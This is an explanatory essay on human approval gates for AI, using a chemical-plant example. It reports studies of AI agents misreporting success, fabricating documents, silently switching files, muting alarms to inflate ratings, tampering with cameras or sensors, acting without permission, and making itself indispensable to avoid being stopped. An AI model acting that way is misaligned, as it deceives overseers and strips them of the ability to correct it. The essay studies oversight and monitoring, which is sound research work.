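Philosophers have long debated a similar standard for what is good for a person. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water and wants to drink it doesn't benefit from getting what they want. Many have therefore proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want for them.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) responds to David Enoch's challenge to these theories. Enoch argues that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. He concludes that improving a person's desires makes sense only if the desires track something independent of them. Sobel replies that people need information to know what they are choosing, much as a taster rinses their mouth to find out which ice cream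 they prefer.

Enoch's challenge doesn't undermine the factual part of the engineer's job. Whether the tank contains a cleaning agent is a matter of fact, and a sober engineer is better able to find out. But no gauge shows how much danger to the town is justified by delivering on time, and that is the question on which the sedated engineer and the sober one differ.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had attacked the ideal adviser directly. crazy88, co-author of an essay on whether AI could use idealised human wishes, sets out four objections:

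- The ideal adviser's views change over time, and nothing shows which moment should count.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may spoil a person for judging another. An adviser could live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, but remembering a life afterwards may be very unlike living it.
- Living so many lives might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to perfection might think that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

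Opening a valve doesn't require anyone to compare whole lives, so the objections about amnesia and madness hardly apply. The adviser's changing views are still a problem for the plant, because the imagined engineer might refuse after an hour and approve after a week. The essay considers a parliament of simulated versions of a person, who vote and bargain. A gate can more simply treat disagreement among the versions as a refusal, since silence already means no. The worry about perfection also applies, because an imagined engineer who understood every pipe might judge the real staff so limited that the AI should stop asking them.

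*Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs Sobel's argument, replies that the argument depends on the ideal judge never making a mistake. No judge meets that standard, so demanding it would rule out every ethical system. This reply works well enough for a theory of well-being, but it is less reassuring for an approval gate meant to catch rare disasters, because the imagined engineer has to be right about the unusual tank.

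According to a review by Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati argued that people may not care about what their ideal adviser cares about. For example, someone who lacks the empathy to appreciate how bluntness hurts their friends may be unmoved by an empathetic adviser's advice. Rosati also argued that an adviser able to appreciate every kind of life would have no personality left from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks she doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible, and notes that her arguments apply only to an adviser with full information, not to one who knows what a person is capable of knowing. That favours a modest standard for the plant, such as the judgement of the same engineer when rested and sober, with the tank's records and an hour to read them.

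Even then, the AI might act on an approval that the real engineer would never give. The plant can avoid this by using the imagined verdict only as a veto, so that valve 12 opens only if the real engineer approves and the AI predicts that the rested, sober engineer would too. Drugging the engineer would then achieve nothing if the prediction was accurate, and a wrong prediction could block a transfer but couldn't start one without the real engineer's approval. Because the AI may gain from a convenient prediction, checks that don't involve it, such as a reaction test at the start of each shift, would also help.

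### The engineer on prescribed stimulants

A rule that counts only the decisions of unaltered operators gives the wrong result for some engineers. Suppose an engineer with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder takes a prescribed stimulant. With it, they read every line of a request and refuse the acid transfer. Without it, they would skim the request and approve. The drug has changed the engineer's judgement, but the decision they make on it is the right one for the plant. The definition of valid approval handles this case correctly because it requires the operator to be competent, which the medicine helps them to be, and doesn't require them to be free of drugs.

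Consenting to a drug doesn't make an engineer's approvals any safer, since they could freely take a prescribed dose that made them overconfident. Even a drug that improved their judgement would be a problem if the AI had slipped it into their coffee. The resulting approvals might be sound, but an AI that can control when the engineer is alert can also make them less alert when it chooses.

If the engineer and their doctor agreed, the plant could compare the engineer's answers to simulated requests with and without the medicine. The better state should count as normal when predicting what the engineer would say. An AI with the causal design would not help keep the engineer in that state, since it would have no reason to remind them to take their pills, though it would have no reason to hide the pills.

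## When the operator lacks information the AI has

A sober engineer who is under no threat and reads every line can still approve mixing acid with a cleaning agent if the request doesn't mention the cleaning agent. The engineer may reason correctly from a description that is false, incomplete or impossible to check. The press is a false approval if the engineer would have refused had they known what was in the AI's records.

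A description can go wrong in several ways, and most of them don't require an AI that wants to deceive anyone.

| Failure | Example at the plant | Does it require intent to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The AI has worked out that the holding tank contains cleaning agent, but writes "empty" to get approval | Yes |
| Selective reporting | The AI quotes a gauge that reads zero and leaves out the cleaning record | No. The AI may be hiding the record, or it may have learned that short requests succeed |
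| Tampered instruments | The gauge reads zero because someone or something has altered it | Not always. The AI may have put the gauge into a power-saving mode for an unrelated reason |
| Honest omission | The AI has the cleaning record but doesn't realise that it matters | No |

A false statement isn't always a lie either. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes simulated robots that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success just to end the task, and the test could not show which. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the plant's AI sends a helper program to inspect the tank and repeats the helper's wrong answer, the engineer gets a false description even though the AI hasn't lied.

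### When asking is not the best policy

The original off-switch game assumed that the human knows what the AI's action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the human and the AI different pieces of the truth. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code alone is worth 0, and running it is worth:

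| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth −1 on average and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and approves. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the legacy code contributes (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, so the modern code contributes 5 / 4 = 1.25. The total is 7/4, the best the two can do without talking to each other. The AI serves the human better by sometimes acting without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing.

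The human can't tell from the request which code it concerns. If the AI could add one word, "legacy" or "modern", the human would approve only the two combinations that work. The AI would then ask every time, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. At the plant, the engineer might know what the holding tank's lining can withstand, while the AI knows how strong the acid is. If the AI included the acid's strength in its request, it would no longer have a reason to open the valve by itself.

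The paper proves this in general. If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. If the AI instead knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, more information or more communication never lowers the best result the pair can achieve, but it can change how often the AI asks in ways that are hard to predict:

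- Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often.
- Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less often.
- Adding a single message to those the AI can send can turn an AI that always asks into one that hardly ever does.

To show the effect of informing the human, the paper adds a version 1.1 and changes the payoffs. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always asking, and the average payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking and asking only about the other, and the average payoff is 4/3. The type it asks about is useful on version 1.1 and very harmful on version 1.0. A human who can tell these versions apart can infer the type of code from the request and approve it only where it works.

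Some people will decide without considering why the AI has asked. Giving such a person more information can make the result worse, so an AI trying to help may have a reason to leave them less informed.

These results assume that the human and the AI have the same goal, make a single decision and both know the rules, and that the human is rational and loses nothing by answering. The paper shows that the odd cases exist, but not how often they arise. The 7/4 policy is a poor argument for letting the plant's AI skip the gate, because an AI with a different goal would skip it in different cases. The example is a better reason for the plant to improve its requests than to make fewer of them.

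### The diamond and the camera

Extra detail helps only if it is accurate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could get the truth from an AI that knows more than they do. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to follow:

1. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions.
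2. People judge samples of the predicted video, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best judgement, and carries them out.

A plan that stops the thief produces a good video, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. People will approve either kind of plan, however carefully they watch the video.

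Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every camera, and the researchers consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They would prefer to ask the AI what happened. The prediction model must contain some trace of the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. They therefore propose adding a "reporter", a component that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

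The obvious way to train a reporter, using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, would reward two very different reporters equally. A "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever people are right, and disagree when the AI has fooled them. If people label 10 of 1,000 training cases wrongly, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the human simulator.

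At the plant, a human simulator would answer the question "Is the holding tank empty?" by predicting what the engineer would conclude from the gauge. If the gauge is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, and the engineer will think a second source has confirmed the reading.

Christiano and colleagues reject any training method that fails in a single plausible case, so their argument doesn't show that a human simulator is the likely result. They think it plausible that the simple method would produce a direct translator, since the model already has the answer and only has to express it. But the reporter's good record on easy questions wouldn't show the engineer which kind it was. Developers could avoid the problem by not building AIs that choose plans people can't follow, but the researchers worry that such AIs would be so effective that somebody would build them anyway.

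### Training on what the raters can see

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments could see the whole answer but had little time to check it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people rate an AI's work without seeing all of it. In the paper's example, an AI installs software and the rater reads only a log. The AI can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

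The same thing could happen at the plant. Suppose an AI in training attempts a transfer that succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 10 and a failure −10, or −15 if the AI has muted the alarm, because then nobody responds. With the alarm on, the log shows every result, so the average rating matches the true average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. With the alarm muted, the log still shows successes, but a failure leaves it empty.

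The rater knows that an empty log could mean that the AI hid a failure or that it attempted nothing, which is worth 0. If the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure, they rate an empty log −15h. When h is 0.2, muting the alarm gets an average rating of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, although its true value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. Training on these ratings teaches the AI to mute the alarm. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that more than two-thirds of empty logs hide a failure.

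Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the rater infers from what they can see. The rater's overestimate and underestimate are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

An AI shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average E⁺ and a higher apparent score than the truly best policy. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average E⁻ but also a lower true score than that policy, because it has spent too much effort proving its work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An AI trained by very suspicious raters might likewise produce fifty pages of evidence for each transfer and so miss the delivery.

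They proved that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, training that settles on a worse policy because it looks better to the rater must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof doesn't require the AI to want to deceive anyone, but it assumes that raters' choices follow a simple statistical rule. The researchers consider this assumption optimistic because real raters make further errors.

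One remedy is to adjust the training to account for what the rater couldn't see. In four small simulations with artificial raters, standard training never found the best policy. The adjusted training found it three times, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck. This method requires an accurate model of what raters believe, and sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information. In the installation example, a successful attempt leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so no number of ratings could show how much people dislike the suppression.

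Automated ratings can have the same weakness. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes an agent that tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the delivery tool rejected the attempt. The agent apologised for the error in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in another. Both runs received full reward because the automatic checker assessed only the final state of the system, not what the agent had told the user.

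### Plans and reports from today's agents

People who use office and coding agents can now often rely on a description of the work instead of the work itself. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers often drafted a plan with the agent, then treated it as a faithful account of what the agent did. They rarely watched the agent work, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough.

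An operator can't safely assume that an agent will follow its plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers whose agents reinterpreted an agreed plan, changed its criteria or widened the task. The finished product may also not show how the agent made it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that commands an agent ran or secrets it read may never appear in the code a developer reviews. The plant's engineer has a similar problem, because the final level in the holding tank doesn't show which pipes the acid went through.

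Some developers supervise agents more closely. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers planned carefully, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and did not let them run completely on their own, although they didn't always read the code.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when they can't do what the user asked. They named the problem "agentic upward deception", after employees who hide failures from their bosses. Their definition compares two verdicts. If Φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, R is the agent's final report, τ is the record of what it actually did and g is the user's goal, upward deception occurs when

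Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

In other words, the agent reports a success that didn't happen. The formula doesn't include the agent's beliefs, so it also covers honest mistakes.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. When the file reader was broken, Kimi-k2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did best, failing to report it in 27.5%. In another set of tasks, the agent couldn't open the file the user had named but could open one with a similar name. In 90% of these cases, GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without disclosing the switch. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the original. Nobody had encouraged the agents to lie, and changing their instructions helped only a little.

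An engineer could easily receive a fabricated inspection report like this. But every task contained an obstacle, so the rates don't show how often agents conceal failures in ordinary work. Stronger models have also since replaced the ones tested.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records. In 162 of them (37%), they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session, a user complained that some database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and announced that the tables would now exist, but its new routine discarded every instruction to create them. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

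Many of the faulty claims in those reports may have been minor, and the reports described finished work rather than actions awaiting approval. At the plant, though, the engineer often uses a report on one job to decide on the next request. If the AI reports that it has flushed the holding tank, the engineer will rely on that when deciding about valve 12.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, gives a sense of how far to trust such a report. Each AI system made 75 attempts. A system that used OpenAI's Astra wrongly claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and two that used Anthropic's Opus did so in 34% and 27%. But the engineer needs to know what share of success claims are false. The benchmark's counts imply that 3 of the Astra system's 57 claims were false, or about 5%, compared with 13 of 49 and 11 of 41 for the Opus systems, or about 27% each. The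 Opus systems made more false claims partly because they failed more often.

Admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but an agent usually has little to gain by inventing a failure.

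### Evidence that doesn't come from the AI

The plant could install a chemical sensor in the holding tank and connect it directly to the engineer's panel. The engineer could then use the readings to catch a false description, whether the AI had lied or made a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if the human "can independently see into the loop".

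An independent sensor works only if the AI can't interfere with it or with what it measures. An AI that controls a water line might rinse the sensor without touching its wiring. Someone must also have chosen the right thing to measure, since a level gauge won't detect a thin layer of cleaning agent. Christiano and colleagues' doubts about sensors are about AIs that can fool every instrument around them. But for a plant with known chemicals and a limited number of valves, separate sensors are probably the most useful protection available today.

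Showing the engineer the AI's raw log beside its summary would expose some omissions, provided the log is complete, the AI can't edit it, and the engineer has the time and skill to read it. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study could look at their agents' logs but mostly didn't, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce records faster than people can meaningfully review them. Linking each claim in the summary to the log entry that supports it would help, because the engineer could then check "tank flushed on Tuesday" against one line instead of searching thousands. The AI's written reasoning is another possible source of information, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee this way.

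A second AI could read the log for the engineer. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records and gives its reasons. Its macro-F1 score, which balances missed problems against false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, was 93% on 419 reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The same team labelled the reports, so the labels may suit its own categories, but the comparison suggests that a checker does better with specific instructions about what to look for.

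Such a checker can compare a report with the records, but can't tell whether the records match the tank. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers could not settle 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't establish the state of the work. Checkers can also be misled by the same signs as people. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), some agents read a user's data, changed nothing and announced that they had finished. AI judges tended to take a longer, more complicated series of actions as evidence of success.

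One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. The agents' agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both rely on the same outdated cleaning record, as it would be with two engineers.

The engineer can also ask questions whose answers are easy to check. Asking "Who last cleaned the holding tank, and with what?" gets a name and a chemical that the engineer can confirm by telephone, while asking "Is the transfer safe?" invites reassurance. But the engineer has to know enough to ask about cleaning. A standard list of questions would help with familiar dangers, and the engineer could also ask the AI what it hasn't verified.

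An AI can learn what the engineer usually checks, so the engineer should choose what to check at random, after the AI has answered. Suppose each request contains ten factual claims, one of them false, and the engineer checks one claim per request. The chance of catching the false claim is only 10% per request, but the chance of catching at least one over twenty requests is about 88%. Random checks will therefore probably expose an AI that often gives false descriptions, but they are likely to miss a single false one. Before a transfer that could release gas, the engineer should check every claim that safety depends on and keep valve 12 shut if any can't be confirmed.

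## Whether a human can be the judge of safety

Suppose the plant has fixed every failure described so far. Only the engineer can send the approval signal. The engineer is sober and under no pressure, has read the whole request, and has every relevant fact in the AI's records. Their approval is valid, but they may still be wrong about what will happen when the acid reaches the tank.

How much that matters depends on what people take the approval to do. Someone who relies on the gate might be making any of these claims:

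- Approval is evidence that an action is safe.
- Approval makes an action permissible.
- Approval makes an action safe.

### Evidence, permission and safety

Approval doesn't make an action safe. Suppose two engineers get the same request about a dirty tank on different nights, and one approves it while the other refuses. The acid would react with the cleaning agent on either night. If "safe" meant "approved", an engineer could never approve something dangerous by mistake.

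Few people would defend that definition, but developers come close to adopting it when they train an AI to maximise approval. Christiano, in *In defense of maximization*, describes approval as a proxy for good consequences. He warns that the two seem especially likely to diverge at the extremes, where the overseer may give the highest rating to an action they have misunderstood.

Whether approval makes an action permissible depends on the approver's authority. The plant's managers have given the shift engineer the right to approve transfers. A visiting chemist may understand the reaction much better, which would make the chemist's "yes" better evidence of safety, but it wouldn't entitle the AI to open the valve. The engineer's authority also has limits, so they can't give permission to use a neighbouring firm's tank, however safe the transfer would be. Within those limits, the AI must respect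 a refusal even if the engineer is wrong about the chemistry.

As evidence, an approval is only as good as the engineer's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones:

odds of safety after approval = odds before × P(approve | safe) / P(approve | unsafe)

If the engineer approves safe and unsafe requests equally often, approval doesn't change the odds that a request is safe. This would happen if an AI could persuade the engineer of anything, but it can also happen when the engineer has never handled the chemical involved, even if they reliably spot unsafe transfers of familiar chemicals. If nearly all requests involve familiar chemicals, the engineer's overall record will look excellent but be almost no evidence of how well they judge unfamiliar ones.

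### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which human control guarantees a good result on average. Its model describes a stop button, but it also fits an approval gate if any answer other than "approve", including silence, counts as an instruction to stop.

Let H = 0 mean that the human tells the AI to stop, and S = 0 that it does stop. U is the value of the result to the human, with 0 as a neutral level, and U₀ is what that value would be if the AI stopped. The conditions are:

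- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the engineer doesn't approve, the valve stays shut. The "do" means that this must hold even for a refusal that would never normally occur.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o], then H = 0, where o is everything the human observes. The engineer withholds approval whenever letting the AI proceed would be worse on average than stopping it.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping the AI does no harm on average.

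Together these guarantee that E[U] is at least 0. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Divide everything the engineer might observe into cases where letting the AI proceed is worse on average than stopping it, and all other cases.
2. In the cases where proceeding is worse, a vigilant engineer doesn't approve and an obedient AI stops, so the result is the same as stopping.
3. In all other cases, the result is at least as good on average as stopping, because that is how step 1 defined them.
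4. Averaging over all the cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution makes E[U₀] at least 0.

Suppose the holding tank is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and the engineer knows which from a reliable sensor. Opening valve 12 is worth 10 if the tank is clean and −30 if it is dirty, and leaving the valve shut is worth 0.

| Missing condition | What happens | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | The engineer approves only when the tank is clean | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
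| Obedience | The AI opens the valve whatever the engineer answers | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 |
| Vigilance | The engineer approves every transfer | −10 |
| Caution | The AI has let the storage tank get so full that leaving the valve shut would cost 40, so the engineer approves even when the holding tank is dirty | −10 |

In the last row, the engineer is still vigilant because losing 30 is better than losing 40. An AI can avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable, and Carey and Everitt added caution to close this loophole.

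The definition of vigilance assumes the competence that is in doubt. It uses the true averages given what the engineer observes, even if the engineer believes they are different. Suppose there is no sensor, and the AI writes "tank empty" in every request although half the tanks are dirty. Opening the valve is then worth −10 on average, so a vigilant engineer would refuse. An engineer who trusts the message and approves is not vigilant, even if their trust is reasonable. An engineer who refuses everything is always vigilant, but the plant gets no use from the AI. Better information allows a vigilant engineer to refuse less often.

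Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what the human truly values. If developers could write that down, they could build an AI to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AIs debate a plan's merits or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. But the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

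The model also supports the idea that approval matters as a form of authority. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It stops whenever it should, so it serves the user's current values, but it fails the user if they come to want simply to be obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and keeps its user vigilant if and only if, after every such change of mind that leaves the user's vigilance intact, it does at least as well as it would by stopping.

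### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the result. They argue that someone overseeing an AI can reliably reduce risk only if they meet four conditions, which overlap with those in Carey and Everitt's model:

| Condition | At the plant | Closest match in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Refusing keeps the valve shut and prevents the harm | Obedience, and partly caution |
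| Epistemic access | The engineer knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | Vigilance |
| Self-control | The engineer can pay attention and act on their decision | Vigilance |
| Fitting intentions | The engineer wants to prevent accidents | Vigilance |

A person can satisfy one account but not the other. An engineer who refuses every transfer out of laziness is vigilant, but their intentions don't fit the job. An engineer who meets all four conditions may still approve a bad transfer, because Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge for the situation.

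They leave competence out of the definition because they see it as helping a person meet the other conditions. A competent engineer is more likely to know what is in the tank and to stay attentive. But it is then hard to define "sufficient". A plant can specify fairly well what an engineer needs to know for a routine transfer, but not for a plan that no human fully understands.

Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness with blame. On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An engineer who had no way of understanding the chemistry is therefore neither an effective overseer nor responsible for failing to be one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which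 creates an illusion of control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test is better than a checklist when accidents are common enough to count, but it is hard to apply to disasters that may never have happened.

### Reasons to doubt the judge

An engineer can judge whether a single transfer is safe. But a night's schedule might contain 200 valve movements, which form 19,900 pairs, and any pair might bring incompatible chemicals together. The engineer could correctly judge each movement harmless by itself and still miss a dangerous combination. Plans that affect a company or a country would be harder still to judge, because their results also depend on how people react.

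People learn to judge by seeing how their decisions turn out. An engineer soon hears about small leaks, but may never see the kind of disaster the gate is meant to prevent. To show with 95% confidence that the engineer misses fewer than 1% of catastrophic requests, the plant would need to test the engineer on 299 of them and find no misses. It could run this test only in a simulator, which would contain only disasters that somebody had thought of. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* acknowledges a similar limit. Running an evaluation procedure reveals attacks on it that people can then correct, but for some problems even a few failures are too many.

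A good record with today's AI may also be a poor guide to how people will cope with a much more capable one. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this to studying human medicine by experimenting only on lab mice.

Human judgement may break down in unfamiliar situations, much as image-recognition software that does well on ordinary photographs can fail on subtly altered ones. People formed their values and habits of thought in a limited range of circumstances, and nobody knows exactly where those values and habits stop working. An AI could push people past that point without meaning harm. It might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas can adapt, or search for convincing arguments and find persuasive but wrong ones. An AI that did mean harm would have an advantage over one built to protect people, because it is much easier to measure whether someone has changed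 their mind than whether they had good reasons.

People have some protection because they can notice when a quick reaction conflicts with careful reasoning, and at an approval gate they can then withhold approval by doing nothing. But the reaction and the reasoning may both be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to the conclusion they wanted.

Even a judge who foresees every consequence may have bad values. An engineer might correctly predict that a discharge will poison a river and approve it anyway because they don't care about the river. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

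In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) questions whether the human judge always has settled values for the AI to serve. He imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums, to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could sway the decision by putting pictures that favour one nephew on top. A representative selection seems better, but it isn't clear what it should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but if coaxed a little he would admit that he also values flattery. He may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, while misremembering what he was like then. If he asks the valet what makes a charity good, the answer will shape what he values afterwards.

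Armstrong concludes that a powerful AI can't leave people in control over the long run without working out what they truly value, and that once it has worked this out, corrigibility adds little. He still sees a use for weaker versions of corrigibility in AI advisers, as "training wheels".

In the comments, Christiano proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants to change the user's mind, the user can tell it to stop. If it hides this, further questions are likely to expose inconsistencies unless it tells an elaborate set of lies. Armstrong replied that an AI can easily mislead people with true answers.

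Wei Dai raised a case that involves no dishonesty. An AI openly offers to go through the arguments about a moral question, but its grasp of moral philosophy is skewed, and it explains the arguments so clearly that the user accepts a wrong conclusion. Christiano answered that his goal was an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and that he didn't expect to eliminate moral error. Dai still worried that small errors in how the AI influenced people's values could compound.

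This dispute matters little for a single transfer of acid, where the engineer's aims are clear. It matters more when the plant asks the AI to write safety training for its staff, because the AI then helps shape the judgment of the people who will review its requests.

### How the judge might get help

One reply to these doubts is that judging a plan can be much easier than producing it. The AI may have to search through thousands of sequences to find one that empties five tanks without mixing incompatible chemicals. The engineer can check the chosen sequence by following it one valve at a time and looking up whether the chemicals that meet are compatible. But this works only for dangers that the engineer knows how to look up. No similar procedure can confirm that a plan has no harmful effects of any kind.

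The plant can also have the AI ask for approval in small steps. A test transfer of a few litres shows whether the contents react before much gas can form. Small steps can still add up to a large mistake. If the AI moves 0.2 cubic metres at a time into a tank with room for 1.5, every request looks harmless until the eighth makes the tank overflow. Each request should therefore include the running total as well as the next step.

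Other AIs could help the engineer find flaws. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, one AI proposes each action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. The other 1% of the time, a second AI can challenge the proposal. If it does, a human scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other AIs. The first AI learns to propose whatever would score best if the human reviewed it. A chemical plant couldn't leave 99% of dangerous actions unexamined, but it could let the second AI challenge all of them.

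Christiano lists what has to be true for this to work. The AIs must be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. With their help, the human must be able to evaluate a proposal as well as someone as clever as the AIs could. The AIs must not learn to undermine the evaluation, for example with a proposal that impairs the judgement of anyone who reads it. An earlier version of the design used a slightly weaker AI to filter what the human saw. Christiano dropped the filter after realising that the stronger AIs might implicitly communicate with it.

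Schulman would have the AI teach the operator and then give them a quiz. This could make up for some missing expertise, but an AI that writes both the lesson and the quiz can leave the cleaning agent out of both. The plant should get at least some of the questions from another source and include simulated requests in which the engineer has to find the danger without a hint.

### Experiments with human judges

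At an ordinary approval gate, the operator hears one AI argue for its own proposal. Researchers who study AI debate use the term "consultancy" for a similar arrangement, in which a judge questions a single AI arguing for an answer that may be right or wrong. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements in experiments with 507 people. Each question was about a little-known development in science or technology and had one true and one false answer. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

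| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for an answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then human discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Discussion added nothing to the gain from debate. Even the best arrangement left about a third of the answers wrong, compared with half for guessing.

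The evidence for debate over consultancy is weaker than it may look in the table. Judges in the debate condition started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points higher, but judging by the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

Among people who had seen a debate and were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of everyone. A plant that accepted only approvals this confident would therefore avoid some errors, but in this sample it would have discarded almost three-quarters of the judgements, and a quarter of those it kept would still have been wrong.

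*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. When the consultant argued against what a judge already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges with mainstream scientific views. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. An engineer who rightly suspects that a tank is dirty may therefore be more likely to judge wrongly after hearing only the AI's side.

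Another AI isn't a reliable substitute for a human judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though the fall may have been chance. They also gave some AI judges false beliefs and let the judges deliberate in panels of three. When all three were copies of one model, outnumbered judges changed their answers 25.8% of the time if they were right and 17.7% of the time if they were wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often if they were wrong. These judges were weaker than the best current models, which might do better.

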